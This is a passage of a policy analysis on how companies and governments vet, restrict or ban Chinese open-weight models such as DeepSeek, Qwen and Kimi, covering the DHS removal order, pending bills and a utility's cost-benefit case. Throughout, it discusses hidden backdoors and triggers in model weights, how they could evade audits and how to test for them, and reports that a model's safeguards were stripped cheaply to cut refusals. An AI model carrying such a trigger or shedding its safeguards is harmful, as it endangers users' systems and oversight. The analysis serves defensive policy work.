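DoorDash's security rules are better suited to models that nobody can audit. Uren quotes the company as treating "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". It also permits only secure file formats, checks files against hashes and uses several overlapping guardrails. The file formats and hashes protect against malware and tampering. Distrusting the outputs can also limit the harm from a backdoor, even if DoorDash never learns that the backdoor exists. This works better when a program can easily check the output, such as whether a proposed refund is below $50.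 It works less well for code, because no program can reliably check that 200 lines contain no hidden flaw.

DoorDash said that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A company can shorten that delay by requiring teams to test a substitute before they get approval to use a model. A tested substitute would also help if the model's licence changed or its developer stopped publishing weights.

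Cursor told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk", according to a passage of their report quoted by Mint. It did not promise to stop using them. "Geopolitical risk" could mean, for example, that the US government might restrict the models, customers might refuse them, or the Chinese government might withhold future ones. None of these would be evidence of a flaw in Kimi. Cursor also needs Kimi less than it did, because SpaceX bought Cursor in August and is developing its Grok models with Cursor's help. SpaceX would have a commercial reason to prefer Grok even if everyone trusted Moonshot.

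### Rules at other companies

Many of the documented corporate bans date from the weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and they mostly cover its online service. Netskope, which filters web traffic for businesses, said at the time that 52 per cent of its customers were blocking the site entirely. A day after announcing a partnership with OpenAI, Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, told its employees not to use DeepSeek because of security fears.

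Naver, South Korea's largest search company, asked its staff not to use any generative AI service that stores data outside the company. This rule guards against data leaks better than Kakao's because it also covers pasting customer records into an American chatbot. It would let staff run Qwen on Naver's own machines, but it doesn't protect against flawed code that Qwen might write there.

A company could sensibly block AI services that receive its prompts and still run a model from one of the same developers in its own data centre, provided it also restricted what the self-hosted model worked on. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state energy company, blocked AI services, including DeepSeek, in February 2025. Saudi Aramco, another state energy company, installed DeepSeek's model in its main data centre, the Wall Street Journal reported that July.

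Companies that allow Chinese models usually give cost as the reason. Slashdot quotes a CNBC article in which the chief executives of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Lindy, an AI start-up, praise the models for their low cost. Their praise doesn't show how either company approves models. Because Coinbase holds its customers' money, it would need much stronger evidence to approve a model that writes wallet software than one that drafts marketing copy.

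### What government guidance asks of a buyer

Security agencies have advised buyers since before R1 existed. The NSA led the work on the 2024 guidance, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, and wrote it for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who run AI developed by others. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises them to inspect an imported model in a separate, secure area and scan it for malicious code before deploying it. It also advises them to verify the model's origin and integrity with hashes and signatures, and to examine the developer's list of data sources if there is one. There is no complete list for Qwen or DeepSeek, so buyers can't carry out this last check, the one that bears most directly on backdoors.

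In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published a later guide that focuses on supply chains and lists "poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious code" among the threats. The agency expanded it in March 2026 with seven partners, including the NSA, Britain's NCSC and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. According to TechInformed, the new edition covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and buyers are supposed to turn its risks and mitigations into questions and requirements for vendors.

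That works for a bank buying a product such as Composer 2, since the bank could have asked Anysphere at launch which base model it had used. It works less well for a free download. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so neither had a contract it could use to demand answers. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* also leaves each organisation to choose its priorities "based on their own risk assessment", so two careful agencies could follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about Kimi.

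Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary but more demanding on this point. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing. It must also assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the documentation with users. Organisations must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, rather than rely only on the developer's scores. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223.

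Almost every open-weight model, including Meta's Llama, counts as poorly documented under the British code because its developer keeps the training data secret. A buyer who follows the code would have to write a justification for Llama as well as Qwen. This seems right, because the two justifications would differ mainly in how they assess the developer's motives, and writing them down would let others challenge that assessment.

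NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives agencies common terms for poisoning and backdoors, and the Australian-led guide maps the risks it covers to that taxonomy. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt its existing catalogue of federal security controls to AI, with separate versions for organisations that use generative models, run agents or develop AI. In December it released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The overlays and profile should help an agency decide who may access a model, what to log and which records to keep about its suppliers, but they don't include a test that can show a model is free of backdoors.

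Two other documents from 2026 are easy to confuse with vetting guidance. In an advisory issued in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That advisory is about copying, not sabotage. The guide to agents described in Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance* is more useful to a buyer. It covers critical infrastructure and defence, and warns that an agent inherits the risks of its language model.

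The table separates the usual steps by what they can do about each danger.

| Step | Malware or a tampered copy | A backdoor in the developer's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check hashes and signatures | Detects changes since release | No help |
| Scan the files in an isolated area | Finds known kinds of malicious code | No help, unless the scanner also searches for learned triggers |
| Ask for the training data sources | Little help | Some help, if the developer answers fully and honestly |
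| Rerun evaluations on the intended task | Little help | Finds a backdoor only if the tests include its trigger |
| Restrict permissions and distrust outputs | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Monitor the model in use | May reveal strange connections | May reveal strange actions, but probably not a subtle flaw in code |
| Justify the choice in writing | No direct help | No direct help, but somebody has to compare the risk with the benefit |

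The first two steps are still worth taking because malicious files on public sites are a proven problem. But recording them under the heading "backdoor check" would mislead whoever signs the form.

### Restrictions outside the United States

In early 2025, several governments took measures against DeepSeek within weeks of one another. These measures differ a good deal in what they cover, though newspapers often listed them together as bans.

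| Place | Measure | Who has to comply | App and online service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection order, 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek, for the data of everyone in Italy | Covered | Not covered |
| Taiwan | Digital ministry's restriction, 31 January 2025 | Public bodies, state schools, state companies and critical infrastructure | Covered | Unclear, though Taiwan already restricted information products that endanger national security |
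| Australia | Home Affairs direction, 4 February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Covered | Unclear: the direction applies to "products, applications and web services" |
| South Korea | Blocks by individual ministries, February 2025 | Their staff, on work computers | Covered | Not covered |
| South Korea | Pause on new app downloads, 15 February to 28 April 2025 | DeepSeek and the app stores | New downloads of the app only | Not covered |
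| Czechia | Cyber agency's warning and government ban, 9 July 2025 | State administration; operators of critical systems must consider the warning | Covered, including the API | Exempt if they run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers |

When DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. A company in Milan that runs R1 on its own server sends DeepSeek no data, so the order gives it no reason to stop using the model.

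South Korea's regulator also acted on privacy grounds. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in Beijing without their consent, and the app returned to the stores after DeepSeek changed its practices. Korean developers kept building on Chinese weights, and nearly half the models in the study of Korean releases mentioned earlier were based on them. This was consistent with the regulator's action, which was meant to protect personal data, since the regulator had made no finding about sabotage.

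Czechia made the clearest distinction, exempting local copies from a measure largely concerned with data that reaches China. The exemption makes sense for that purpose, and it lets Czech researchers study the weights. It would make much less sense if the purpose were to prevent backdoors, since a local copy would keep them. A government worried about sabotage would have to restrict particular uses of the weights, wherever they run.

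Australia's wording creates the opposite problem. An official could reasonably read "products" to include R1's weights, and perhaps a model derived from R1 and released under an American name, but searching devices for DeepSeek's app would find neither. Taiwan has the strongest reason of the five to fear targeted sabotage, and its inclusion of critical infrastructure reflects that. But its ministry cited cross-border transmission and information leaks, not sabotage.

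### One model, two uses at a power utility

The House chairmen have argued that the rules should depend on how a model is used. Their July letter, printed in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), accepted that companies had practical reasons to adopt Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

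Suppose an American utility wants to run a Qwen model on an isolated server. It has downloaded the weights from Alibaba's account, pinned their hashes, rejected pickle files and compared the chat template with Alibaba's version. One team wants to use the model to summarize public documents, such as regulators' consultations. Another wants to use it to help write the software that sends commands to substations.

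Let *A* be the yearly saving over the best substitute, *p* the extra chance each year that Qwen causes serious harm, *c* the share of such cases that the utility's checks would stop, and *H* the cost of the harm. Approval makes sense on these figures if

*A* > *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* < *A* / ((1 − *c*) × *H*)

The second form is more useful because nobody knows *p*. It gives the highest risk the utility could accept, and the utility can then ask whether the evidence supports a lower estimate.

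For the summaries, suppose Qwen saves $30,000 a year. A badly misleading summary might cost $200,000 in wasted work and a poor submission to the regulator, and staff who check the original document would catch half of these errors. The utility could then accept any extra risk below

30,000 / (0.5 × 200,000) = 0.3

or 30 per cent a year. Even someone very suspicious of Alibaba should probably approve this use. The documents are public, and the model needs no tools. The utility should still test for political slant where it might matter. A consultation on Chinese-made solar inverters is an obvious example, since the summary might leave out the security concerns. The team could have another model summarise documents like that one, or just read them.

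For the substation software, suppose the saving is $200,000 a year, a successful attack would cost $1 billion, and reviewers would stop 90 per cent of planted flaws. The highest acceptable risk is now

200,000 / (0.1 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.002

or 1 in 500 a year. The true figure may well be lower, but the utility has little evidence to show that it is. The lack of a documented backdoor in Qwen says more about crude sabotage than about a flaw meant for power companies. They are also plausible targets. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had entered the networks of energy and other infrastructure companies to prepare for possible disruption. This is evidence of a motive, although it also shows that Beijing has ways into a utility that don't require a backdoor in Qwen.

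The utility could test some likely triggers. Many American utilities send commands to substations with a protocol called DNP3. A saboteur who used that name as a trigger could target many of them without choosing a specific utility in advance. Testers could give Qwen hundreds of similar tasks, half with DNP3 and half with Modbus, an industrial protocol common in factories, and compare the flaws in its output. A large difference would be a good reason to reject the model, whatever the cause. Finding no difference would lower *p* a little, but would not rule out other triggers, such as a future date.

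On these numbers, the utility should refuse the second use and pay the extra $200,000, provided the substitute's code is at least as secure. The condition matters because *p* measures the difference between the two models, and accidental flaws count as much as planted ones. The utility should therefore give both models the same tasks and have reviewers judge the code without knowing which model wrote it. If the substitute did much worse, the engineers might be better off writing the substation software themselves. A future law could leave the utility no choice, since Yeni Şafak reports that the House committees want Chinese models removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

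The refusal doesn't have to cover all code. A script that draws charts from published electricity prices is closer in risk to the summaries, as long as it runs where it can't reach the control network.

The approval should name the permitted use, the exact files and the team, and lapse when the team wants to install a new version from Alibaba. It also needs enforcement, because anyone with access could use the Qwen model that summarises consultations to write substation code. The utility could give access only to the regulatory team and keep the server separate from its code repositories. It could also require programmers to record which model they used for each change, so that reviewers can find the code if somebody later discovers a trigger in that model.

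## The DeepSeek removal order and proposed US restrictions

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars DeepSeek from civilian federal purchasing and requires agencies to remove its products. Civilian agencies can therefore no longer judge DeepSeek's models separately for each use, as the utility did with Qwen. As of late November, proposals to restrict other Chinese models, or their use by private companies, had not been adopted.

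### What the order requires

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which grew out of the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explains the procedure. An interagency council recommends excluding a supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the military and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) for the intelligence agencies. The supplier can appeal to a federal court. The council never publishes its recommendations, so outsiders see only the resulting order.

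The act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone "may" sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or extract data. A backdoor in a model would fit this definition, but officials don't have to show that one exists. The government has also used the act against companies outside China. The first order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from the intelligence agencies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for the department's own purchases. A designation is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the government publishes good reasons for it.

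Sources disagree on the order's date. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes a letter from Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordering the exclusion on 26 June. ExecutiveGov (2026), citing the Federal Register notice, gives 24 July, as does the law firm Wiley in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). MeriTalk also reports that Mullin signed the order on 24 July. The July date is much better supported, and the June date may be a mistake or belong to another letter. In any case, the order was in force for about three months before the public could read it.

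The order requires agencies to keep DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products out of purchasing, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order therefore covers a document search tool that a US vendor builds on R1, even if DeepSeek's name appears nowhere in the tool.

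The civilian order does not cover national security systems. The Department of War and the DNI issued their own orders against DeepSeek without publishing their reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Only the civilian order extends to products developed using DeepSeek. This is odd if the fear is sabotage, since a saboteur would presumably care more about the Pentagon than about civilian agencies. Private use is unaffected, as TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes.

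An agency can ask for an exception, more time or a waiver of certain steps. It has to name the product, explain why it needs the exception (for example, because removal would disrupt a critical function) and describe how it will reduce the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant the request. CyberScoop reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but ExecutiveGov says they must apply within 60 days of the order's issuance. If ExecutiveGov is right, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before publication. DHS will review the order every year.

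CAISI, which tests Chinese models for the government, is part of the Department of Commerce, a civilian agency. It would presumably need an exception to keep DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. Refusing the exception would be a mistake, because it would stop the government from collecting evidence on the models it has banned.

### What contractors must report

The order applies to contractors through a standard clause in their contracts. They must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or any subcontractor supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them in performing the contract, and must report any they find within three business days. For example, they must report a subcontractor's coding tool that runs on R1 if it was used on the contract. Contractors also may not use DeepSeek products on civilian contracts in future.

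The deadline starts when the contractor identifies the product. The clause requires contractors to look only for information they already have, not to conduct an audit. In March 2026, a business customer of Cursor could have searched all its records without learning that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. If Composer 2 had been built on a DeepSeek model instead, a contractor using it could have made a reasonable inquiry, found nothing and complied with the clause while still using a banned product. Contractors will probably find DeepSeek accounts and openly labelled models, but the clause gives them little reason to investigate unlabelled ones. The inquiry would be far more useful if they asked each supplier to name its base model.

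### DeepSeek's servers and DeepSeek's weights

Most of DHS's stated grounds, listed in IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), concern DeepSeek's own service. DHS says DeepSeek has servers in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to companies' infrastructure. The service collects personal information when people create accounts, and it may track their devices. Prompts typed by officials or vendors could reach China and, combined with public information, give its government "actionable intelligence" about American people or programmes.

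These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's app and any software that sends prompts to DeepSeek's API, but they don't apply to R1 running on an isolated server or in an American cloud whose operator keeps its promises. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), even the House committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

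Two of DHS's other grounds could apply to weights that someone else runs. The department warned that DeepSeek's models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and that they could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content. For the first ground, DHS cited research that found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK. But flaws in the app are not evidence about the weights, which run without it. The evidence for the second ground is much better and includes CAISI's tests and CrowdStrike's experiment with the code R1 writes, though neither shows that DeepSeek meant to harm anyone.

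DHS seems to have been thinking mainly about data. Until agencies finish removing the products, it encourages them to monitor traffic, keep better logs and watch for data leaving their networks. Those precautions could reveal an app that sends files to Hangzhou, but not a flawed login page that R1 had written for an agency. Deleting the model would leave that code in place, and the agency would have to find and review it to discover the flaw.

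So the broadest part of the order, on third-party products, has the weakest published support. Czechia banned DeepSeek from government on similar grounds but exempted local copies. DHS could still defend its choice, because agencies would otherwise have to check where every vendor runs its model, and switching is often cheap enough that a small risk of sabotage would justify it. These reasons of convenience and caution would apply even to a model that is probably clean, so DHS could state them without claiming to have found anything wrong with the weights.

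### Bills and state bans

Individual agencies and states restricted DeepSeek before the federal removal order. On 28 January 2025 the White House confirmed that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The same day, the Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access to it. The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states including Texas and Virginia also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. IBTimes UK also lists New York and Tennessee among the states with restrictions on government personnel. These measures address the risk that officials will type confidential material into a Chinese chatbot, but they don't apply to private companies.

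House members introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, and a Senate version followed within weeks. Both bills single out one company's product, so an agency could comply with such a law and still install Qwen.

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act*, introduced in June 2025 by the Republican Rick Scott and the Democrat Gary Peters, would cover many more developers. The council created by FASCSA would have 60 days to list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", and would update the list at least every 180 days. A company could get its product removed from the list by certifying, with supporting information, that no foreign adversary had made it. Agencies would have to consider excluding and removing listed AI supplied by certain companies, including those based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, those in which companies or people from these countries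 hold at least a 20 per cent stake, and those under their direction or control.

That only requires agencies to consider a ban, so the bill is weaker than its reputation suggests. Agencies could also make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical functions, so CAISI could continue testing. But the drafting leaves a gap, because the bill defines a "foreign adversary" as a country, and Alibaba is a company. Read literally, the bill might put only AI made by the Chinese state on the list, though Scott and Peters can hardly have intended that.

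Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, went much further. It would prohibit anyone in the United States from importing AI technology developed or produced in China. On a plain reading, downloading R1 would count as importing it, whether the purpose was to write military software or to study the model's censorship.

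Congress usually passes provisions for the intelligence agencies as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. One provision, catalogued by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, bars the DeepSeek application and its successors from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. It allows exceptions for national security and research. The wording applies more clearly to an app than to a set of model weights. The provision matters less now because the DNI's order already excludes DeepSeek's products.

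| Measure | Who has to comply | What decides whether it applies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order 2026-01 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek made it, or someone developed it using DeepSeek | In force since July 2026 |
| War Department and DNI orders | Military and intelligence agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek or an affiliate supplies it | In force |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Federal employees and agencies | It is DeepSeek's product | Introduced in both chambers in 2025 |
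| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Its supplier's home country, owners or controllers | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Hawley's decoupling bill | Everyone in the United States | China is where someone developed or produced it | Introduced in January 2025 |
| Intelligence provision | Intelligence agencies and their contractors | It is the DeepSeek application or a successor | Largely overtaken by the DNI's order |
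| State bans | State employees, mostly on government devices | Usually that it is DeepSeek's service | In force in several states |

Congress does not appear to have passed any of the three bills. In November the House committees were still recommending a ban on Chinese models across the federal government, which would have been largely unnecessary if the No Adversarial AI Act had become law with strong agency bans.

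### Sanctions, hosting and public disclosure

The executive branch began to consider wider measures after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks, and costs much less than comparable American models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists measures that officials suggested in the following weeks: a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on the models in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure rules, and export controls on what Americans could buy from abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions against Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by copying American models.

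An emergency order against downloads might not survive in court. The statute that gives the president these powers does not let him block imports of "informational materials", and judges relied on that exception when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Free downloads of model weights might also qualify. Sanctions on Moonshot could have more effect on cloud companies. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. Amazon probably couldn't sign one if Moonshot were under full sanctions, but a small firm that had already downloaded K3 for its own use could keep running it.

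The Commerce Department can also restrict technology suppliers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using this power to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. Commerce could target a single developer, as it did with Kaspersky in 2024, or ban a category of product, as it did with connected-car technology from China and Russia in January 2025. The options officials discussed in July also included liability for hosts.

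By November the administration was considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without restricting it, which could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support, according to the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

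A label would have let Cursor's customers apply their own rules to Composer 2, but it would help Airbnb's guests much less. A guest who reads "We use Qwen" still doesn't know whether Alibaba receives their messages (Airbnb says it does not) or whether the model can issue refunds. A buyer may reasonably avoid a supplier before anyone has tested its product, so *Test, Standardize, Restrict* goes too far in calling such labels meaningless without public test results. A label would be much more useful if it also included where the model runs and what it can do, but a rule meant to shame companies is unlikely to require that.

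### What the House committees found

The two House committees called their November report "Beijing's AI Playbook". Its fifth finding, about growing risks, comes closest to the question of backdoors. According to Bot Mutiny, the finding cites research on models writing less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, a description that matches CrowdStrike's experiment with R1. The report did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. Its classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but the public can't assess it.

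Much of the rest concerns what attackers can do with a capable model. The chairmen write that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits on its own, and Bot Mutiny reports that stripping its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut refusals from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. In September and October, hackers breached several South Korean banks. According to public accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are serious dangers, but the banks were harmed by someone else's use of DeepSeek, so removing it from their own computers or from every American agency would not have protected them.

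The committees also found that the Chinese military wants these models. A July tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Armies buy useful software, so this demand is weak evidence that the developers would sabotage customers. It could also be slight evidence against a general backdoor, since the military would be exposed to it too, unless it had a clean version or knew how to avoid the trigger.

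The recommendations would extend the DeepSeek order to all models from Chinese developers. Congress or the administration would bar these models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak adds that federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for them. The committees also want systematic government testing of Chinese models, the bill of materials mentioned earlier, and an American open-weight programme.

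Limiting a ban to sensitive functions in power grids or water systems makes good sense, for the same reasons that applied to the utility's substation software. The ban on using these models in contract work is much cruder. A landscaping company that mows a federal courthouse's lawn might use a scheduling app built on Qwen. Unless the waiver covered such cases, the company would have to give up the app for that contract, even though a hidden trigger in it could do little more than disrupt the mowing schedule.

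The government has used Qwen, Alibaba's model, for a similarly harmless purpose. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using it to help people search proposed regulations. The DHS order did not prohibit this because it names only DeepSeek. Confidentiality hardly matters here because the documents are public, but officials should check whether the search hides rules that Beijing dislikes.

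The committees also want CISA to coordinate reports of AI-related incidents and an independent board to investigate serious ones. This recommendation has attracted less attention than the others but may do more to expose a backdoor. If attackers broke into six companies through similar flaws in their code, each company might blame a careless programmer. But an investigator who learned that the same model had written the code for all six, and had written safer code for everyone else, would have a reason to search for a trigger.

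### The advisory on copying

News reports often mention the DHS order alongside a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of distilling American models by training on their answers. They say the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, used proxies to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium accounts among teams of developers. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

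If the accusation is right, American developers have lost something valuable and the Chinese companies broke those developers' terms of use. That doesn't mean Qwen contains a trigger. The conduct is slight evidence that the companies are willing to deceive foreign companies, but copying a rival helps a developer sell its models, while sabotaging a customer could ruin the developer. Nor does the state's awareness show that it gave an order. Knowing that some of Qwen's training text came from Claude barely helps an agency judge whether Qwen will write safe code for it.

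The accusation is also disputed in at least one important case. Officials said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies distilling other models, and Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, thinks Fable is unlikely to have played a significant role, given the timing. Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, because the June export order had interrupted access. That leaves a little room for copying in the last stage of training.

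Penalties for distillation would therefore be a poor substitute for a security rule, because they would depend on whether a developer had copied Claude, not on whether its model had a backdoor. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends taking complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. American developers would then have to prove their case, and officials would not need to present a commercial dispute as a question of national security.

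### Ban or test

Senator Tom Cotton has made the backdoor argument most directly. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July 2026, quoted by Semafor, he warned that "auditing produces limited assurances" about Chinese open-weight models and asked for a ban covering government agencies and contractors. He is right about auditing, since the experiments with planted triggers show that a determined developer could probably hide one from today's tests. But those results apply equally to a model from Meta, so his case also depends on Beijing being more likely than an American developer to want a backdoor. That is easy to believe when the user is a defence contractor, but it is harder to see what Beijing would gain from a backdoor in a model that a restaurant uses for its menu.

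The House chairmen also fear that waiting for proof will again mean acting too late. They cite Huawei and DJI, a Chinese company whose cheap drones spread among police departments, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. That risk is a good reason to keep models replaceable and find out where they are used. It is a weaker reason for a general ban, since DoorDash said it could switch away from Chinese models in most of its uses almost immediately.

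*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the government test every sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin, and admit only those that pass. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and the risk of losing control of the model. China already screens foreign and domestic models for political content before public release, so it could hardly object in principle. Open weights also let American testers work without the developer's cooperation. The tests are sensible for dangers to the public, but a model that behaved perfectly in all of them could still write flawed code for one ministry, so a pass would do little to address Cotton's concern.

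*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which has the same author as the CNAS report on Chinese models discussed earlier, argues that testing should come before restrictions. Its strongest evidence that results should be public is that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while Commerce's leaders hesitated. However, the paper is too optimistic in calling backdoors "measurable", which is true of jailbreaks and hijacking but not of a backdoor nobody has found.

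The article does identify a real difficulty with restricting only sensitive uses. Code that a start-up writes with one of these models may later end up with a defence contractor. Banning the models everywhere is one answer, but a less burdensome one is for the contractor to ask which model wrote the code and review it before use. It ought to do this anyway, since American models write insecure code too.

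JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that regulators should police "conduct, not code". He would prosecute fraud and theft and let the government decline to buy Chinese models, but would not stop private firms from running them. In July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies also argued against a ban, warning in a letter that it would raise American firms' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey of Y Combinator's network were using open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed another letter two days later. All three make money when people run open models, and their arguments were mostly about competition, so the letters are better evidence of a ban's economic costs than of the harm it would prevent.

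That cost can be very large compared with the harm at stake. Suppose a hotel chain spends $20,000 a year on a Chinese model that translates menus, and the worst plausible sabotage would cost it and its guests $50,000. If an American model cost three times as much, the ban would cost the chain $40,000 a year. It would be worthwhile only if the annual chance of sabotage were above

40,000 / 50,000 = 0.8

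or 80 per cent, even if the American model carried no risk at all. At 30 times the price, the highest ratio the committees give, the extra cost would be $580,000 and the ban would lose money even if sabotage were certain. For code in a missile system, the numbers would point the other way. A single national rule has to treat both alike, which is the best argument for letting the use decide.

### When a derivative counts as Chinese

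Any such rule also needs a test for which products it covers. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Officials could consider who supplies the product, whose weights it is derived from, or whether anyone used a Chinese model in making it. The table shows how each test applies to DeepSeek.

| Product | Test of supplier | Test of ancestry | "Developed using", read broadly |
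|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained R1 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | Covered | Not covered, because the base is Meta's | Covered |
| An American model trained from scratch, partly on R1's answers | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Payroll software that R1 helped to write | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered |

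The No Adversarial AI Act would restrict models according to who supplies them. That makes sense if the concern is who receives the data, but it would miss any backdoor that survived in MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's modified version of DeepSeek-R1. It could also exclude a model trained entirely in Texas by a start-up with a 20 per cent Chinese shareholder, even if its weights were not derived from a DeepSeek or Alibaba model.

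A rule based on ancestry best addresses the fear of backdoors, because a derivative starts as a copy of its base model. But it would not cover the Llama model in the table, which often showed stronger biases than R1 in CrowdStrike's tests. The rule would also have to specify how much retraining makes a derivative exempt. Anysphere's training accounted for about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2, and nobody knows whether that much would remove a backdoor from Kimi. A law could easily set the threshold at 50 or 90 per cent, but no evidence supports either figure.

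DHS's phrase could cover every row. Wiley paraphrases it as products "created using DeepSeek", which might even include software whose programmer copied a function from R1. Few contractors could establish whether any of their subcontractors had done this. If DHS extended the same wording to Alibaba, it might also exclude the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, because some of their training data came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, even though Ai2's records are unusually full.

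DHS could narrow the phrase to cover only products that contain DeepSeek's weights, versions of those weights that someone trained further, or any other model that DeepSeek trained itself. For models trained only on DeepSeek's answers, it could require disclosure and leave the decision to each agency. A contractor could then ask a supplier to name the base model and any models that generated its training data. If the supplier's answer about the base model was doubtful, an expert could compare the weights.

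## American and European open-weight models as substitutes

An agency that removes DeepSeek still needs a model to do the work. Uren found the House committees vague about the risks of Chinese models but thought their plan to build a domestic alternative was their one great idea. A good substitute would have to do the job about as well, at a price people will pay, and give them better reasons to trust it than Qwen or Kimi does.

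### Scores and prices

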